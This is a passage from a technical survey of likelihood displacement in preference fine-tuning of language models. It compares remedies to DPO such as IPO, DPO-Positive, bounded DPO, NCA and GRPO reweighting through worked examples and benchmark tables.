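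To check the cause, they also included the rejected responses in the supervised training before DPO. These responses were then no longer unlikely when DPO began, and the probability of other responses fell more slowly. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) reports the same weakness in vision-language models. According to its analysis, squeezing occurs when the rejected response is an easy negative, one that the model already ranks far below the chosen response. The loss on such a pair is small, but the push on the rejected response can still be disproportionately large.

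### Where the two explanations part

Ren and Sutherland say that their conclusions align well with those of Razin and colleagues. In both explanations, the chosen response can become less likely because training pushes down the rejected response. This can happen even if every label is right, and outputs outside the pair gain probability. The explanations differ on which pairs cause the fall and which outputs gain.

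Squeezing alone does not explain displacement in a model with free scores. DPO also pushes the chosen response up, so for one-token answers the side effects cancel, as with any pair loss. In longer responses they need not cancel, because once the two responses diverge, the model predicts the next token of each from different preceding words. The upward push then acts on one set of predictions and the downward push on another. Ren and Sutherland keep the two pushes separate in their formula for this reason, and leave a closer study of how the pushes interact to later work.

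The single-token experiments are hard to explain by squeezing. Before DPO, Llama-3-8B gave the chosen token "Yes" a probability of 0.99. Because "Yes" was already the most likely output, squeezing should have raised its probability further, but the probability fell to 0.03. The similarity of the output vectors can explain this drop.

Adding a fourth output, D, to the worked example separates the two predictions. Let D have the vector (−0.215, 0) and the hidden state be (−1.04, 0). The probabilities are then 0.05 for A, 0.05 for B, 0.4 for C and 0.5 for D. The same step towards A minus B changes the log-probabilities of A, B, C and D by −0.25s, −1.25s, +1.75s and −1.25s. D is the most likely output, yet it falls as fast as the rejected output, B, because D's vector has no component in the direction of the step.

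This is also a counterexample to a theorem of Jian and colleagues, which states that if a DPO step makes the chosen response less likely, the most likely output gains most of the lost probability. That may be common in practice, but it can't be true of every model. A second claim, that DPO never narrows the gap between the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, is also too strong. When "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, "No" had at most 0.01 to lose, so the gap shrank. A small DPO step only guarantees that the gap between their log-probabilities does not shrink.

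The squeezing effect is a better explanation when responses are long and come from another source. In that setting, Razin and colleagues find it hard to say what kind of response will become more likely, while Ren and Sutherland measured a large shift towards the model's most likely tokens. Jian and colleagues saw a similar effect when they had a small Qwen model answer "11 × 12 = ?" 500 times and trained it on five correct and five incorrect responses. The correct ones became more likely and the incorrect ones less likely, but the model's most likely response, which was in neither group, also became more likely. An unseen output can therefore become more likely even without displacement.

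### When the fall does no harm

A model will almost never produce a long response with a log-probability of −140 word for word, so a fall to −160 makes no direct difference to users. The effect on them depends on whether the probability moves to better or worse responses. The chosen response may also be mediocre compared with what the model usually writes, particularly if a weaker model wrote it, and lowering its probability can then be an improvement.

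A single step can be harmless too. In the one-step test from *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, responses similar in meaning to the chosen one also became more likely. A later fall in the chosen response's probability is harmless if that probability only moves to these similar responses. Razin and colleagues think displacement is often harmless in general training, because DPO has improved how well models follow instructions and perform on benchmarks.

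Cho and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters on 1% of UltraFeedback for 100 passes. The log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses both fell, as did the combined probability of the two responses, so other responses became more likely. The researchers conclude that the model moved towards responses unlike its training data. But the combined probability of two exact texts is tiny even before training, and its fall does not show whether nonsense or good paraphrases became more likely.

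In a separate and less extreme experiment, DPO raised the same model's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 23.0 after supervised fine-tuning to 25.3. Cho and colleagues ran each setting only once. They did not plot the probabilities for this experiment, so it is unclear whether the chosen responses became less likely in the model that improved.

### The downward push over a whole training run

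*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model does better without the push on the rejected response, as one might expect if that push causes the problem. It also tests whether the squeezing effect, which Ren and Sutherland derived for single updates, describes training as a whole.

They took the responses that a model gave at the end of training and, for copies of the model saved during training, measured whether the next update would make those responses more or less likely. The gradient is the sum of an upward push on chosen responses and a downward push on rejected ones, so they could measure the effect of each separately. If squeezing steadily steered the model towards certain responses, the downward push should have made the final responses more likely at every saved copy.

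In a method that makes a model forget unwanted answers and has no upward push, the downward push pointed towards the final responses. In DPO, by contrast, the upward push accounted for most of the movement towards the final responses on held-out prompts from UltraFeedback, the training dataset, and the downward push had no clear effect of this kind. On prompts from another dataset, the upward push pointed towards the final responses early in training and the downward push pointed away from them, but later these directions reversed. The late effect of the downward push appeared in both a model with 2.8 billion parameters and one with 1.7 billion.

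Wang and colleagues then tried removing either the downward push early in training or the upward push later, when each pointed away from the final responses. Either change lowered the win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge model preferred the trained model's response to the supervised baseline's. They interpret this as regularisation, with each push keeping the other from going too far. They did not measure whether the chosen responses became less likely, so the experiment does not show that displacement is useful. The lower win rate is evidence against dropping the rejected responses early in training, even though the push on them can cause displacement.

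## Remedies in preference training and what each one constrains

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down with equal strength. Because both probabilities depend on the same parameters, both can fall. Most remedies change one of these pushes or make both stop sooner. Others take account of responses outside the pair or change which pairs the model trains on.

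The three-answer example from the previous section shows what changing the balance can do. The chosen answer A and the rejected answer B each start with a probability of 0.3, the unseen answer C starts with 0.4, and training moves only the hidden state. The table gives the relative change in each log-probability after one small step, for a fixed push on A and a varying push on B:

| Push on B, relative to the push on A | A (chosen) | B (rejected) | C (unseen) | Margin |
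|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | −0.50 | −1.50 | +1.50 | +1.00 |
| 0.8 | −0.22 | −0.92 | +0.86 | +0.70 |
| 0.6 | +0.06 | −0.34 | +0.22 | +0.40 |
| 0.4 | +0.33 | +0.23 | −0.43 | +0.10 |
| 0.2 | +0.61 | +0.81 | −1.07 | −0.20 |

A starts to rise when the ratio drops below 0.64, but C keeps rising until the ratio reaches about 0.53. When the ratio is below a third, B rises faster than A, so the step weakens the preference for A over B that it was meant to strengthen.

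### Holding up the chosen response

The most direct remedy is the one speech researchers used, cross-entropy on the right output:

loss = log(1 + exp(−β·m)) + α × (−log π(chosen))

Here α multiplies the cross-entropy, and the DPO term has weight 1. Pang and colleagues used such a loss in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024). That same year, Zhihan Liu and colleagues derived the added term as protection against over-optimisation, in which a model exploits errors in the reward it learns from.

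Cho and colleagues give the resulting push as β·σ(−β·m) + α on the chosen response and β·σ(−β·m) on the rejected one. With β = 0.1, DPO contributes 0.05 to each at the start. In the three-answer example, an α of 0.02 would be too small to make A rise, but 0.05 would be enough. With an α of 1, the push on the rejected response would be about 0.05 times the push on the chosen one, and B would rise faster than A. DPO's contribution fades as the margin m grows while α stays the same, so training gradually turns into plain imitation of the chosen responses.

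The value of α is hard to interpret without knowing how the cross-entropy is scaled. If an implementation averages it over the tokens of a 200-token response, an α of 1 adds only 0.005 to the size of the gradient with respect to that response's log-probability, a tenth of what DPO contributes at the start of training. Similarly, the acoustic scale made the weights in frame smoothing hard to compare.

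Cho and colleagues found that an α of 1 could be too high. When they trained for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback, it pushed the probability of the chosen responses towards 100% and moved the model far from the reference model. This was a severe test, because so many passes over so little data make memorisation more likely.

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, intervenes only when the chosen response has become less likely than it was under the reference model. It replaces the margin m in DPO's loss with

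m − λ × max(0, log(π_ref(chosen)/π(chosen)))

While the penalty is active, the push on the chosen response is 1 + λ times the push on the rejected one. Once the chosen response is back at its starting probability, the pushes are equal again. In the example with λ = 1, A would therefore hover around 0.3 while B's probability moved to C. Cho and colleagues saw something similar in a small network with four prompts and four responses to each. For one prompt, DPO-Positive left the chosen response's probability almost unchanged and failed to suppress some of the unseen responses.

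They also compared these losses on Qwen2.5 models, using IFEval to test how well the models follow instructions and GSM8K to test them on school mathematics:

| Loss | IFEval, 0.5 billion parameters | IFEval, 7 billion | GSM8K, 0.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPO with cross-entropy | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |

Each figure comes from a single run. IFEval has 541 prompts, so its scores have standard errors of nearly two points, which is larger than any IFEval difference in the table. Both remedies kept the chosen responses from becoming less likely in the 100-pass run, but they barely changed the benchmark scores.

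### Bounding the margin

DPO treats nearly every preference as certain, so no finite margin is large enough. Label smoothing assumes instead that some share of the labels is wrong. For a flip rate of 0.1, the loss is

−0.9 × log σ(β·m) − 0.1 × log σ(−β·m)

The loss is lowest where σ(β·m) = 0.9, or β·m = log 9 ≈ 2.2. Below that point, training pushes m up with strength β × (0.9 − σ(β·m)). The push falls to zero at the minimum, and beyond it training pushes m back down.

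IPO, the loss that Azar and colleagues proposed in 2023, gives the margin itself a target:

loss = (m − 1/(2β))²

With β = 0.1 the target is 5. If some judges disagree, their pairs pull towards −5, and the best margin is the average of the two targets. These are the best margins for the three losses with β = 0.1:

| Judges who prefer the chosen response | DPO | DPO with a flip rate of 0.1 | IPO |
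|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 22 | 15 | 4.0 |
| 100% | infinite | 22 | 5.0 |

Neither label smoothing nor IPO constrains unseen outputs. Both losses depend only on the margin and push the two responses equally hard, so the model moves in the same direction as with DPO but stops earlier. In the three-answer example with β = 1, training with label smoothing would stop when A's probability had fallen from 0.3 to 0.009 and C's had risen to 0.99. IPO would stop much sooner, at a margin of 0.5, with A at 0.19 and C at 0.69. This fits the one-token experiments of Razin and colleagues, in which IPO and DPO produced similar displacement.

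Groups that invented neither DPO nor IPO have found mixed results when comparing the two. In *MaPPO*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters. IPO scored higher than DPO on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical questions (53.0 against 45.5), but lower on AlpacaEval 2.0, which has 805 more varied prompts (27.8 against 32.0). Both tests use a judge model to compare the answers with those of a version of GPT-4. In *GAW-PO*, Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) measured averages of 40.7 for IPO and 41.0 for DPO over 11 benchmarks.

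### Weakening the push on the rejected response

Cho and colleagues' own method, bounded DPO, limits what the model can gain by making the rejected response less likely. It replaces π(rejected) in the margin with the mixture λ·π(rejected) + (1 − λ)·π_ref(rejected). With λ = 0.5, the mixture never falls below half of the reference probability, so driving the rejected response's probability to zero adds only log 2, or 0.69, to the margin. The push down on the rejected response starts at half the strength of the push up on the chosen one, and drops to one eleventh by the time the rejected response's probability has fallen to a tenth of its reference value.

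Cho and colleagues prove that if every step lowers the loss, the chosen response keeps at least 1 − λ times its reference probability. With λ = 0.5, the log-probability of a long response that starts at −130 could fall only to −130.7. But the proof covers a single pair, and in ordinary training a step that lowers the average loss can still raise the loss on some pairs.

For a single pair, the best solution under bounded DPO gives the chosen response a probability of 1, as it does under cross-entropy. Bounded DPO therefore does not keep the model near the reference model indefinitely, although it did in the 100-pass run. It had the best scores in the benchmark comparison, with 27.2 and 74.3 on IFEval for the two model sizes and 30.0 on GSM8K. Every value of λ that Cho and colleagues tried beat DPO.

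DPO-Shift, the method of Yang and colleagues, multiplies the rejected response's log-ratio by a constant weight f, usually a little below 1. The loss then depends on shifts common to both responses, which cancel out in DPO. If the log-probabilities of both responses fall by 100, DPO's margin stays the same, but the weighted margin with f = 0.95 falls by 5. With f = 1.05, the same fall raises the margin by 5, which probably explains why a Llama-3-8B model trained with 1.05 soon produced unreadable text.

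Yang and colleagues also show that the weight can reduce the margin. Compared with one DPO step from the same point, the chosen response's log-probability gains in proportion to (1 − f) × g⁺ · g⁻, where g⁺ and g⁻ are the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities. The margin changes in proportion to (1 − f) × (g⁺ · g⁻ − g⁻ · g⁻). The difference in parentheses was negative for 81.7% of the test pairs, so for most of them the weight leaves a smaller margin than the DPO step does.

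They scored the models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions on which a judge model rates answers from 1 to 10:

| Weight on the rejected response | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | 6.51 | 6.88 |
| 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| 0.9 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| 0.8 | 6.73 | 6.87 |
| 0.7 | 6.50 | 6.58 |
| 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |

Three of the ten constant weights they tried beat DPO on Llama, and none did on Qwen. However, a weight that rose from 0.95 to 1 during training reached 7.04 on Qwen. The effect on likelihood was far larger. With a weight of 0.95, the perplexity of the chosen responses in the test data was 4.5, compared with 19.0 for DPO. But that weight did not improve on DPO's MT-Bench score for either model, so restoring the likelihood of the chosen responses does not by itself produce better answers. Yang and colleagues report that DPO-Shift won most direct comparisons when the weight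 was close to 1. But the judge had to consider how close each answer was to a reference answer from the dataset, which favours a method that keeps such answers likely.

Lan and colleagues' method, MaPPO, has the same form, except that each pair gets its own weight. The weight is the difference between the scores, from 0 to 1, that a reward model gives the two responses. In one example, two correct solutions to a math problem about a printer score 0.95 and 0.91. DPO would separate them as forcefully as any other pair, while MaPPO gives the rejected one a weight of 0.04. The log-probability of the chosen solution fell from −14.3 to −121.5 after DPO training, but rose to −10.4 after MaPPO training. That of the rejected solution fell to −443.2 with DPO and −321.1 with MaPPO. The large drop even with MaPPO presumably came from training on other pairs.

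MaPPO beat DPO on all three benchmarks for all seven models in the main comparison, which ranged from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The gains on Arena-Hard were between 3.7 and 13.7 points. The method needs a reward model, which DPO was designed to avoid. The main tables compare training with and without the weights but don't include a constant weight with the same average, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from the reward model's scores and how much from a weaker push on rejected responses in general.

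Dutulescu and colleagues ran that kind of control for their own method, GAW-PO, which weights single tokens. A rejected response usually contains much that is right, such as correct intermediate steps, and DPO penalises all of it. GAW-PO works in four steps:

1. For each pair, compute the direction in which the parameters would have to move to make the chosen response more likely, and also average these directions over the whole dataset.
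2. For each rejected token, compute the direction that would make that token more likely, and take its dot product with both directions from the first step. The larger product is the token's score s.
3. Divide each score by the largest absolute score in the same response, and set the token's weight to σ(−s).
4. Train with DPO, multiplying each rejected token's log-ratio by its weight.

A token whose penalty would also hurt the chosen response thus gets a low weight. Since the scaled scores lie between −1 and 1, the weights lie between 0.27 and 0.73, so every token receives less than three quarters of its usual penalty. To save computation, Dutulescu and colleagues measure the directions in a small set of added parameters. Computing the weights still took about 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for a training run, but one set of weights can be reused for many runs.

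They trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model with values of β from 0.2 down to 0.002, the most aggressive setting. DPO did best at around 0.02 and then got sharply worse, losing almost all of its performance at 0.002. GAW-PO kept improving and had its best average at 0.002. These are the results at that setting, next to those of the model before preference training:

| Weights on rejected tokens | Average of 11 benchmarks | HumanEval+ (programming) | BBH (reasoning) |
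|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 39.9 | 68.8 | 44.4 |
| Random, between 0 and 1 | 44.5 | 53.9 | 64.0 |
| 0.489 for every token | 45.7 | 62.4 | 65.0 |
| From gradients | 47.8 | 75.4 | 67.8 |

The constant weight of 0.489 is the average of the gradient-based weights. It accounts for about three quarters of the improvement over the starting model, so most of the robustness comes from lowering the weights overall, regardless of which tokens they apply to. Varying the weight by token adds another 2.1 points, more than half of which comes from HumanEval+, where the constant weight left the model worse than before training.

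The constant-weight control is equivalent to DPO-Shift, since giving every rejected token a weight of 0.489 multiplies the rejected response's whole log-ratio by 0.489. Yang and colleagues found a weight of 0.5 clearly worse than DPO, but here a similar weight prevented the damage that DPO would have done. The best weight evidently depends on how aggressive the training is.

### Anchoring the pair to everything outside it

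Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, start from noise-contrastive estimation. They show that DPO is a special case of its ranking form, which compares responses only with each other. Their remedy, NCA, uses the yes-or-no form, which judges each response separately. With r as β times a response's log-ratio, the loss for a pair is

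−log σ(r_chosen) − ½ log σ(−r_chosen) − ½ log σ(−r_rejected)

Adding the same amount to both values of r now changes the loss. The first two terms balance when σ(r_chosen) is 2/3, so the best value of r_chosen is log 2. With β = 0.1, the chosen response is then 1,024 times as probable as under the reference model, an increase of only 6.9 in log-probability. At the start of training, the pushes on A and B in the three-answer example are equally strong, and A would dip at first. As A falls, the push on it strengthens while the push on B weakens, and A recovers.

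The theory behind NCA treats exp(r) as the factor by which a response's probability has changed. This is exact only for β = 1. With β = 0.1, exp(r) is the tenth root of that factor, so the guarantee does not carry over unchanged.

Guo and colleagues locate the gap in DPO itself. Writing d for β·m, one can split the loss for a pair into two parts:

log(1 + exp(−d)) = −d/2 + ½ × [log(1 + exp(−d)) + log(1 + exp(d))]

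The first part drives the responses apart with constant force. The second acts as a regulariser, pulling d back to zero regardless of which response the judges preferred. Guo and colleagues prove that if this second part covered all pairs of possible responses, it would reach its minimum only when the model equalled the reference model. DPO computes it only on the labelled pair, where a shift common to both responses leaves it unchanged.

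The regulariser needs no labels, so it can cover responses that nobody has judged. Guo and colleagues' proximalized preference optimisation (PRO, unrelated to the translation method) adds the single extra answer that stands for all unlabelled responses. In the version for pairs, the loss also compares the chosen and the rejected response with this extra answer and treats both comparisons as ties. The method needs hardly more computation than DPO. Guo and colleagues prove that a finite best solution exists if the regulariser has enough weight.

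The table shows where each loss would lead in the three-answer example with β = 1 and unlimited training:

| Loss | A (chosen) | B (rejected) | C (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| DPO | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| DPO with any amount of cross-entropy | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| DPO-Positive, λ = 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.70 |
| DPO with a flip rate of 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.001 | 0.990 |
| IPO | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
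| Bounded DPO, λ = 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| DPO-Shift, weight 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| DPO-Shift, weight 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| NCA | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Proximalized, half the weight on the labelled pair | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.37 |

Label smoothing, IPO and the proximalized loss keep all three answers possible, but only the proximalized loss also makes A more likely. For several other losses, the outcome depends on the geometry of the example. In the earlier example with a single shared weight, adding cross-entropy stopped the right output's decline but did not reverse it.

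The example also makes the proximalized loss look better than it would in practice, because C is the only unseen answer. In a real model, two long responses might each have a log-probability of −130, so all the others together hold practically the whole probability before and after training. Fixing their total then constrains nothing. Comparing each labelled response with the extra answer just pulls that response towards its own reference probability. This limits displacement, but an unseen bad response could still take probability from unseen good ones without changing the loss. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot tell unseen responses apart, but consider this a minor problem because nearly all of them start out extremely unlikely.

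In their experiments, they tuned β separately for each method and reported the best results. These are some of them for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on UltraFeedback:

| Loss | AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length | MT-Bench | IFEval | ARC (science questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.4 | 5.52 | 19.2 | 61.8 |
| NCA | 17.2 | 6.03 | 26.4 | 58.6 |
| Proximalized, for pairs | 20.2 | 6.06 | 29.0 | 61.3 |

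The proximalized loss had the best score on three of the four tests. Its largest lead over DPO was on IFEval, where NCA also did well. In a separate run on Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless answers, DPO's responses became much longer during training while its win rate fell. Length and win rate both stayed about level with the proximalized loss.

Another experiment shows that the strength of the regulariser can matter a great deal. The proximalized loss can also train on single responses labelled good or bad. Guo and colleagues discarded 99% of the good ones, so training consisted almost entirely of lowering the probability of bad responses. With the settings that had worked on the full data, the model won only 5.6% of comparisons and produced many repeated, meaningless tokens. Raising β tenfold or a hundredfold did not solve the problem, but raising the regulariser's weight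 from 2.5 to 17.5 increased the win rate to 57.2%, higher than the 53.4% reached with the full data.

### Changing the pairs

Changing the training pairs can also reduce displacement. Razin and colleagues' filter removes the pairs with the highest similarity scores before training and leaves the loss unchanged. It also discards comparisons between similar answers, which may contain the finest distinctions. In machine translation, the best pairs were similar in length but differed clearly in quality. The useful pairs may be comparable but not nearly identical, and the similarity score measures only one of these properties.

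Ren and Sutherland propose supervised training on both the preferred and rejected responses before DPO. This weakens the squeezing effect by making the rejected response more likely when DPO starts. The drawback is that the model first learns to produce answers that people rejected.

Fresh samples address staleness. Tajwar and colleagues argued for training on the model's own responses in a 2024 paper on preference fine-tuning, and Lan and colleagues' experiments include a useful comparison. In the offline version, the starting model wrote eight responses to every prompt, and the best and the worst formed the pair. In the iterative version, the model trained on a third of the prompts at a time and wrote new responses before each round. Both versions therefore used the model's own responses, and they differed mainly in how old these were:

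| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0, DPO offline | AlpacaEval 2.0, DPO iterative | Arena-Hard, DPO offline | Arena-Hard, DPO iterative | Arena-Hard, MaPPO offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 18.2 | 17.1 | 14.2 | 14.3 | 18.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 22.5 | 29.5 | 22.4 | 25.6 | 29.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 20.2 | 19.7 | 29.2 | 36.6 | 35.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.0 | 33.8 | 45.5 | 46.9 | 59.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 46.3 | 51.1 | 81.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 |

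Newer responses raised the Arena-Hard score in every case, though sometimes by very little, and had mixed results on AlpacaEval. For four of these five models, weakening the push on the rejected responses raised the Arena-Hard score more than refreshing the data did. A pair of fresh samples can also still lack the right contrast, as in Razin and colleagues' pairs, where both responses were refusals.

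### What the remedies cost, and who has tested them

Any loss that raises the chosen response's likelihood makes the model depend on the quality of that response. If a weaker model wrote it, cross-entropy trains the stronger model to imitate its mistakes, whereas a pure comparison can still teach the model which of two mediocre answers is better. Yang and colleagues blame this kind of overfitting for the poor results with low weights on the rejected response. It may also help to explain why lowering that weight helped more in Lan and colleagues' experiments, where the chosen responses were the best of eight from the model itself. Yang and colleagues used UltraFeedback's original responses, which came from other models. The two groups also used different base models and benchmarks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

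Keeping the likelihood of preferred responses from falling does not always improve the final model. Chen and colleagues compared NCA, which protects this likelihood, with InfoNCA, which extends DPO to several rated responses and, like DPO, lets it fall. Both used four rated responses per prompt. InfoNCA scored 7.63 on MT-Bench and NCA 7.52, and InfoNCA also did better on an earlier version of AlpacaEval. In direct comparisons with DPO, NCA won 59.4% of the time and InfoNCA 56.9%. Chen and colleagues see NCA's main benefit in mathematics and programming, where correct answers can vary less. A fall in the likelihood of correct answers would probably do more harm there.

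The results above for bounded DPO, MaPPO, GAW-PO and proximalized preference optimisation all come from the researchers who developed them. Such comparisons can favour the new method when the settings are unequal. In Dutulescu and colleagues' main comparison, GAW-PO beat DPO by 0.97 points on average, but with a learning rate of 0.00001, five times DPO's. Their sweep over β is the fairer test because it used the same learning rate for both methods.

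Outside researchers have done some testing of the older remedies. Cho and colleagues tested added cross-entropy and DPO-Positive as competitors to their own method, and neither remedy beat DPO on all three tests. Guo and colleagues, also outsiders, compared NCA with DPO and got results that depended on the benchmark. DPO-Shift has the least direct outside support, because the constant-weight control in the GAW-PO experiments tested its loss only at a single, very low β.

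## Reinforcement learning on groups of sampled answers

Preference methods usually train on pairs from a fixed dataset. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, the model answers each question several times, and the loss compares these answers with one another. Developers use it mainly for mathematics, programming and other tasks where a program can check the result. The set of alternatives is still small, often only eight answers, but the model generates a new set at every step. Training therefore constrains unseen outputs much more than it does with fixed pairs, at least while the samples are fresh.

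### How GRPO scores a group

For each question, training goes through four steps:

1. The current model samples a group of answers.
2. A checker gives each answer a reward, typically 1 if the final result is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Subtracting the group's mean reward from an answer's reward, and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, gives that answer's advantage.
4. The update raises the log-probability of every token in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it in those with a negative one, in proportion to the advantage.

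If a share p of the answers is right, each right answer has an advantage of (1 − p)/√(p(1 − p)) and each wrong one −p/√(p(1 − p)), as Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, show. For groups of eight this gives:

| Right answers in the group | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
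| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

Training strongly raises the probability of a correct answer when correct answers are rare in its group, and strongly lowers the probability of a wrong answer when wrong answers are rare. If all eight answers in a group are wrong, the group provides no training signal.

Step 3 subtracts the mean, which is the baseline, so the advantages in a group always add up to zero. Adding the same amount to the log-probabilities of all eight answers therefore leaves the group's objective unchanged. The same is true for preference pairs and for the candidate sets of minimum risk training.

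### What fresh samples change

With GRPO, the next draw limits this freedom. If training made all eight answers less likely, other answers would gain probability, the next group would contain some of them, and their rewards would then enter the loss. The policy gradient, the rule on which GRPO builds, makes this exact. If the answers y come from the current model π, then

average of (r(y) − V) × gradient of log π(y) = gradient of the sum of π(y) × r(y) over every output y

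Here r(y) is the reward and V is the baseline, which has no effect on average because the probabilities of all outputs add up to 1. The sum on the right is the expected reward over all outputs. The two models in the four-output example at the start had the same pair loss, but with a reward of 1 for A and 0 for everything else, their expected rewards are 0.6 and 0.01. When rewards are 0 or 1, dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of the average step on a question but not its direction.

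The three-answer example from preference training shows the difference between one group and the average. A is right and has a probability of 0.3, while B (0.3) and C (0.4) are wrong. Suppose each group has two answers, so only groups with one right and one wrong answer give a signal. These are the relative changes in log-probability after one small step:

| Wrong answer in the group | A (right) | B (wrong) | C (wrong) |
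|---|---|---|---|
| B | −0.50 | −1.50 | +1.50 |
| C | +2.60 | +4.60 | −5.40 |
| Average over fresh groups | +1.27 | +1.99 | −2.44 |

A group that contains B gives the same harmful step as direct preference optimisation (DPO). But 57% of the useful groups contain C instead, and on average A becomes more likely. B also becomes more likely at first, because its vector resembles A's. As C becomes rarer, more groups compare A with B, and training can then separate the two.

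This guarantee holds only on average over many draws. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time produces no right answer in 92% of its groups of eight, so it learns nothing from most groups on such hard problems. Larger groups would include a right answer more often, but Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, found no improvement beyond eight answers per group on their mathematics data.

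### Wrong answers with mostly right steps

A wrong answer to a mathematics problem often shares most of its steps with a right one. When GRPO penalizes a wrong answer, it lowers the probability of those shared steps as well as the mistake, as DPO does.

Deng and colleagues measured the effect on three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. For each question they sampled eight answers, kept the group if it contained both right and wrong ones, and made a single GRPO update from the original parameters. Many right answers gained very little likelihood, and some lost it. Deng and colleagues call both outcomes lazy likelihood displacement. The term is broader than likelihood displacement in DPO, which requires a fall in likelihood. When they removed the downward pushes, the gains were often several times as large, although with one model some right answers gained less than under GRPO.

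The questions with the smallest gains had wrong answers that were nearly right, or right but in the wrong format. In one example, the model had to count the nine odd primes below 30. One wrong answer listed the primes correctly but stopped its list of odd numbers at 27, so it missed 29 and counted eight. GRPO penalises that whole answer, including the correct list of primes.

Their remedy extends Razin and colleagues' similarity score to groups and to single tokens. For each token of a wrong answer, it compares the model's hidden state at that position with its hidden states in the right answers, and gives more weight to positions where the model's prediction errors are similar. If the score is above a threshold, training reduces or removes the token's penalty. In the one-update test, this raised the likelihood of right answers more than doing the same for an equal number of random tokens.

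The effect on accuracy is less clear. Deng and colleagues report averages over five mathematics tests, but two of these are very small. AIME24 has 30 questions and AMC has 40, so a single question moves the score by 3.3 or 2.5 points. The last two columns leave out these two tests:

| Model | Five tests, GRPO | Five tests, reweighted | Three larger tests, GRPO | Three larger tests, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
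| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 11.7 | 12.7 | 17.0 | 17.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 28.5 | 33.0 | 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33.9 | 36.3 | 42.6 | 41.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 41.1 | 41.9 | 45.0 | 45.2 |
| The same, trained on harder problems | 37.8 | 39.6 | 45.6 | 44.7 |

Reweighting improves all five averages over the full set, but on the larger tests it improves only three of the five results and worsens the others. Removing the downward pushes altogether lowered the five-test average of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 41.1 to 39.8. As in preference training, making the right answers more likely did not reliably improve the model.

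Near misses can also be the most useful wrong answers. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a finding by Hamdan and Yuret that near misses give a much stronger learning signal than random wrong answers, and trains a separate model to write wrong answers with plausible reasoning. The two findings are compatible because a near miss shows exactly where right and wrong reasoning diverge, but a uniform penalty also applies to everything they share.

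Models that use tools have the same problem over longer sequences. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) analyses models that search for information in several rounds. The text returned by the search tool stays in the context, but training counts only the model's own tokens. According to the paper's theorem, right answers gain less likelihood, or lose it, when the wrong answers are similar to them or when the model gave the wrong answers a low probability. The second condition follows from the softmax. A training step that lowers a token's probability changes its score in proportion to 1 minus that probability, so the factor is 0.1 for a token with a probability of 0.9 and 0.99 for one with a probability of 0.01.

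### Training on mistakes alone

If downward pushes mainly did harm, a model trained on nothing else should get worse. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, tried this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They sampled eight answers to each of 7,500 competition problems and trained one copy only on the right answers and another only on the wrong ones. The table gives the share of test problems that each model solved at least once in 1 or 256 attempts:

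| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| Right answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| Both, with a weight of 0.1 on right answers | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

Training on wrong answers alone improved first-attempt accuracy almost as much as GRPO did, and the model still solved as many MATH problems within 256 attempts as before. Training on right answers alone lowered the share of MATH problems solved within 256 attempts by 5.7 points. With Qwen3-4B, training on right answers alone brought no improvement, while GRPO and training on wrong answers alone both reached about 94% on MATH. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so differences in its last column come from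 just a few of them.

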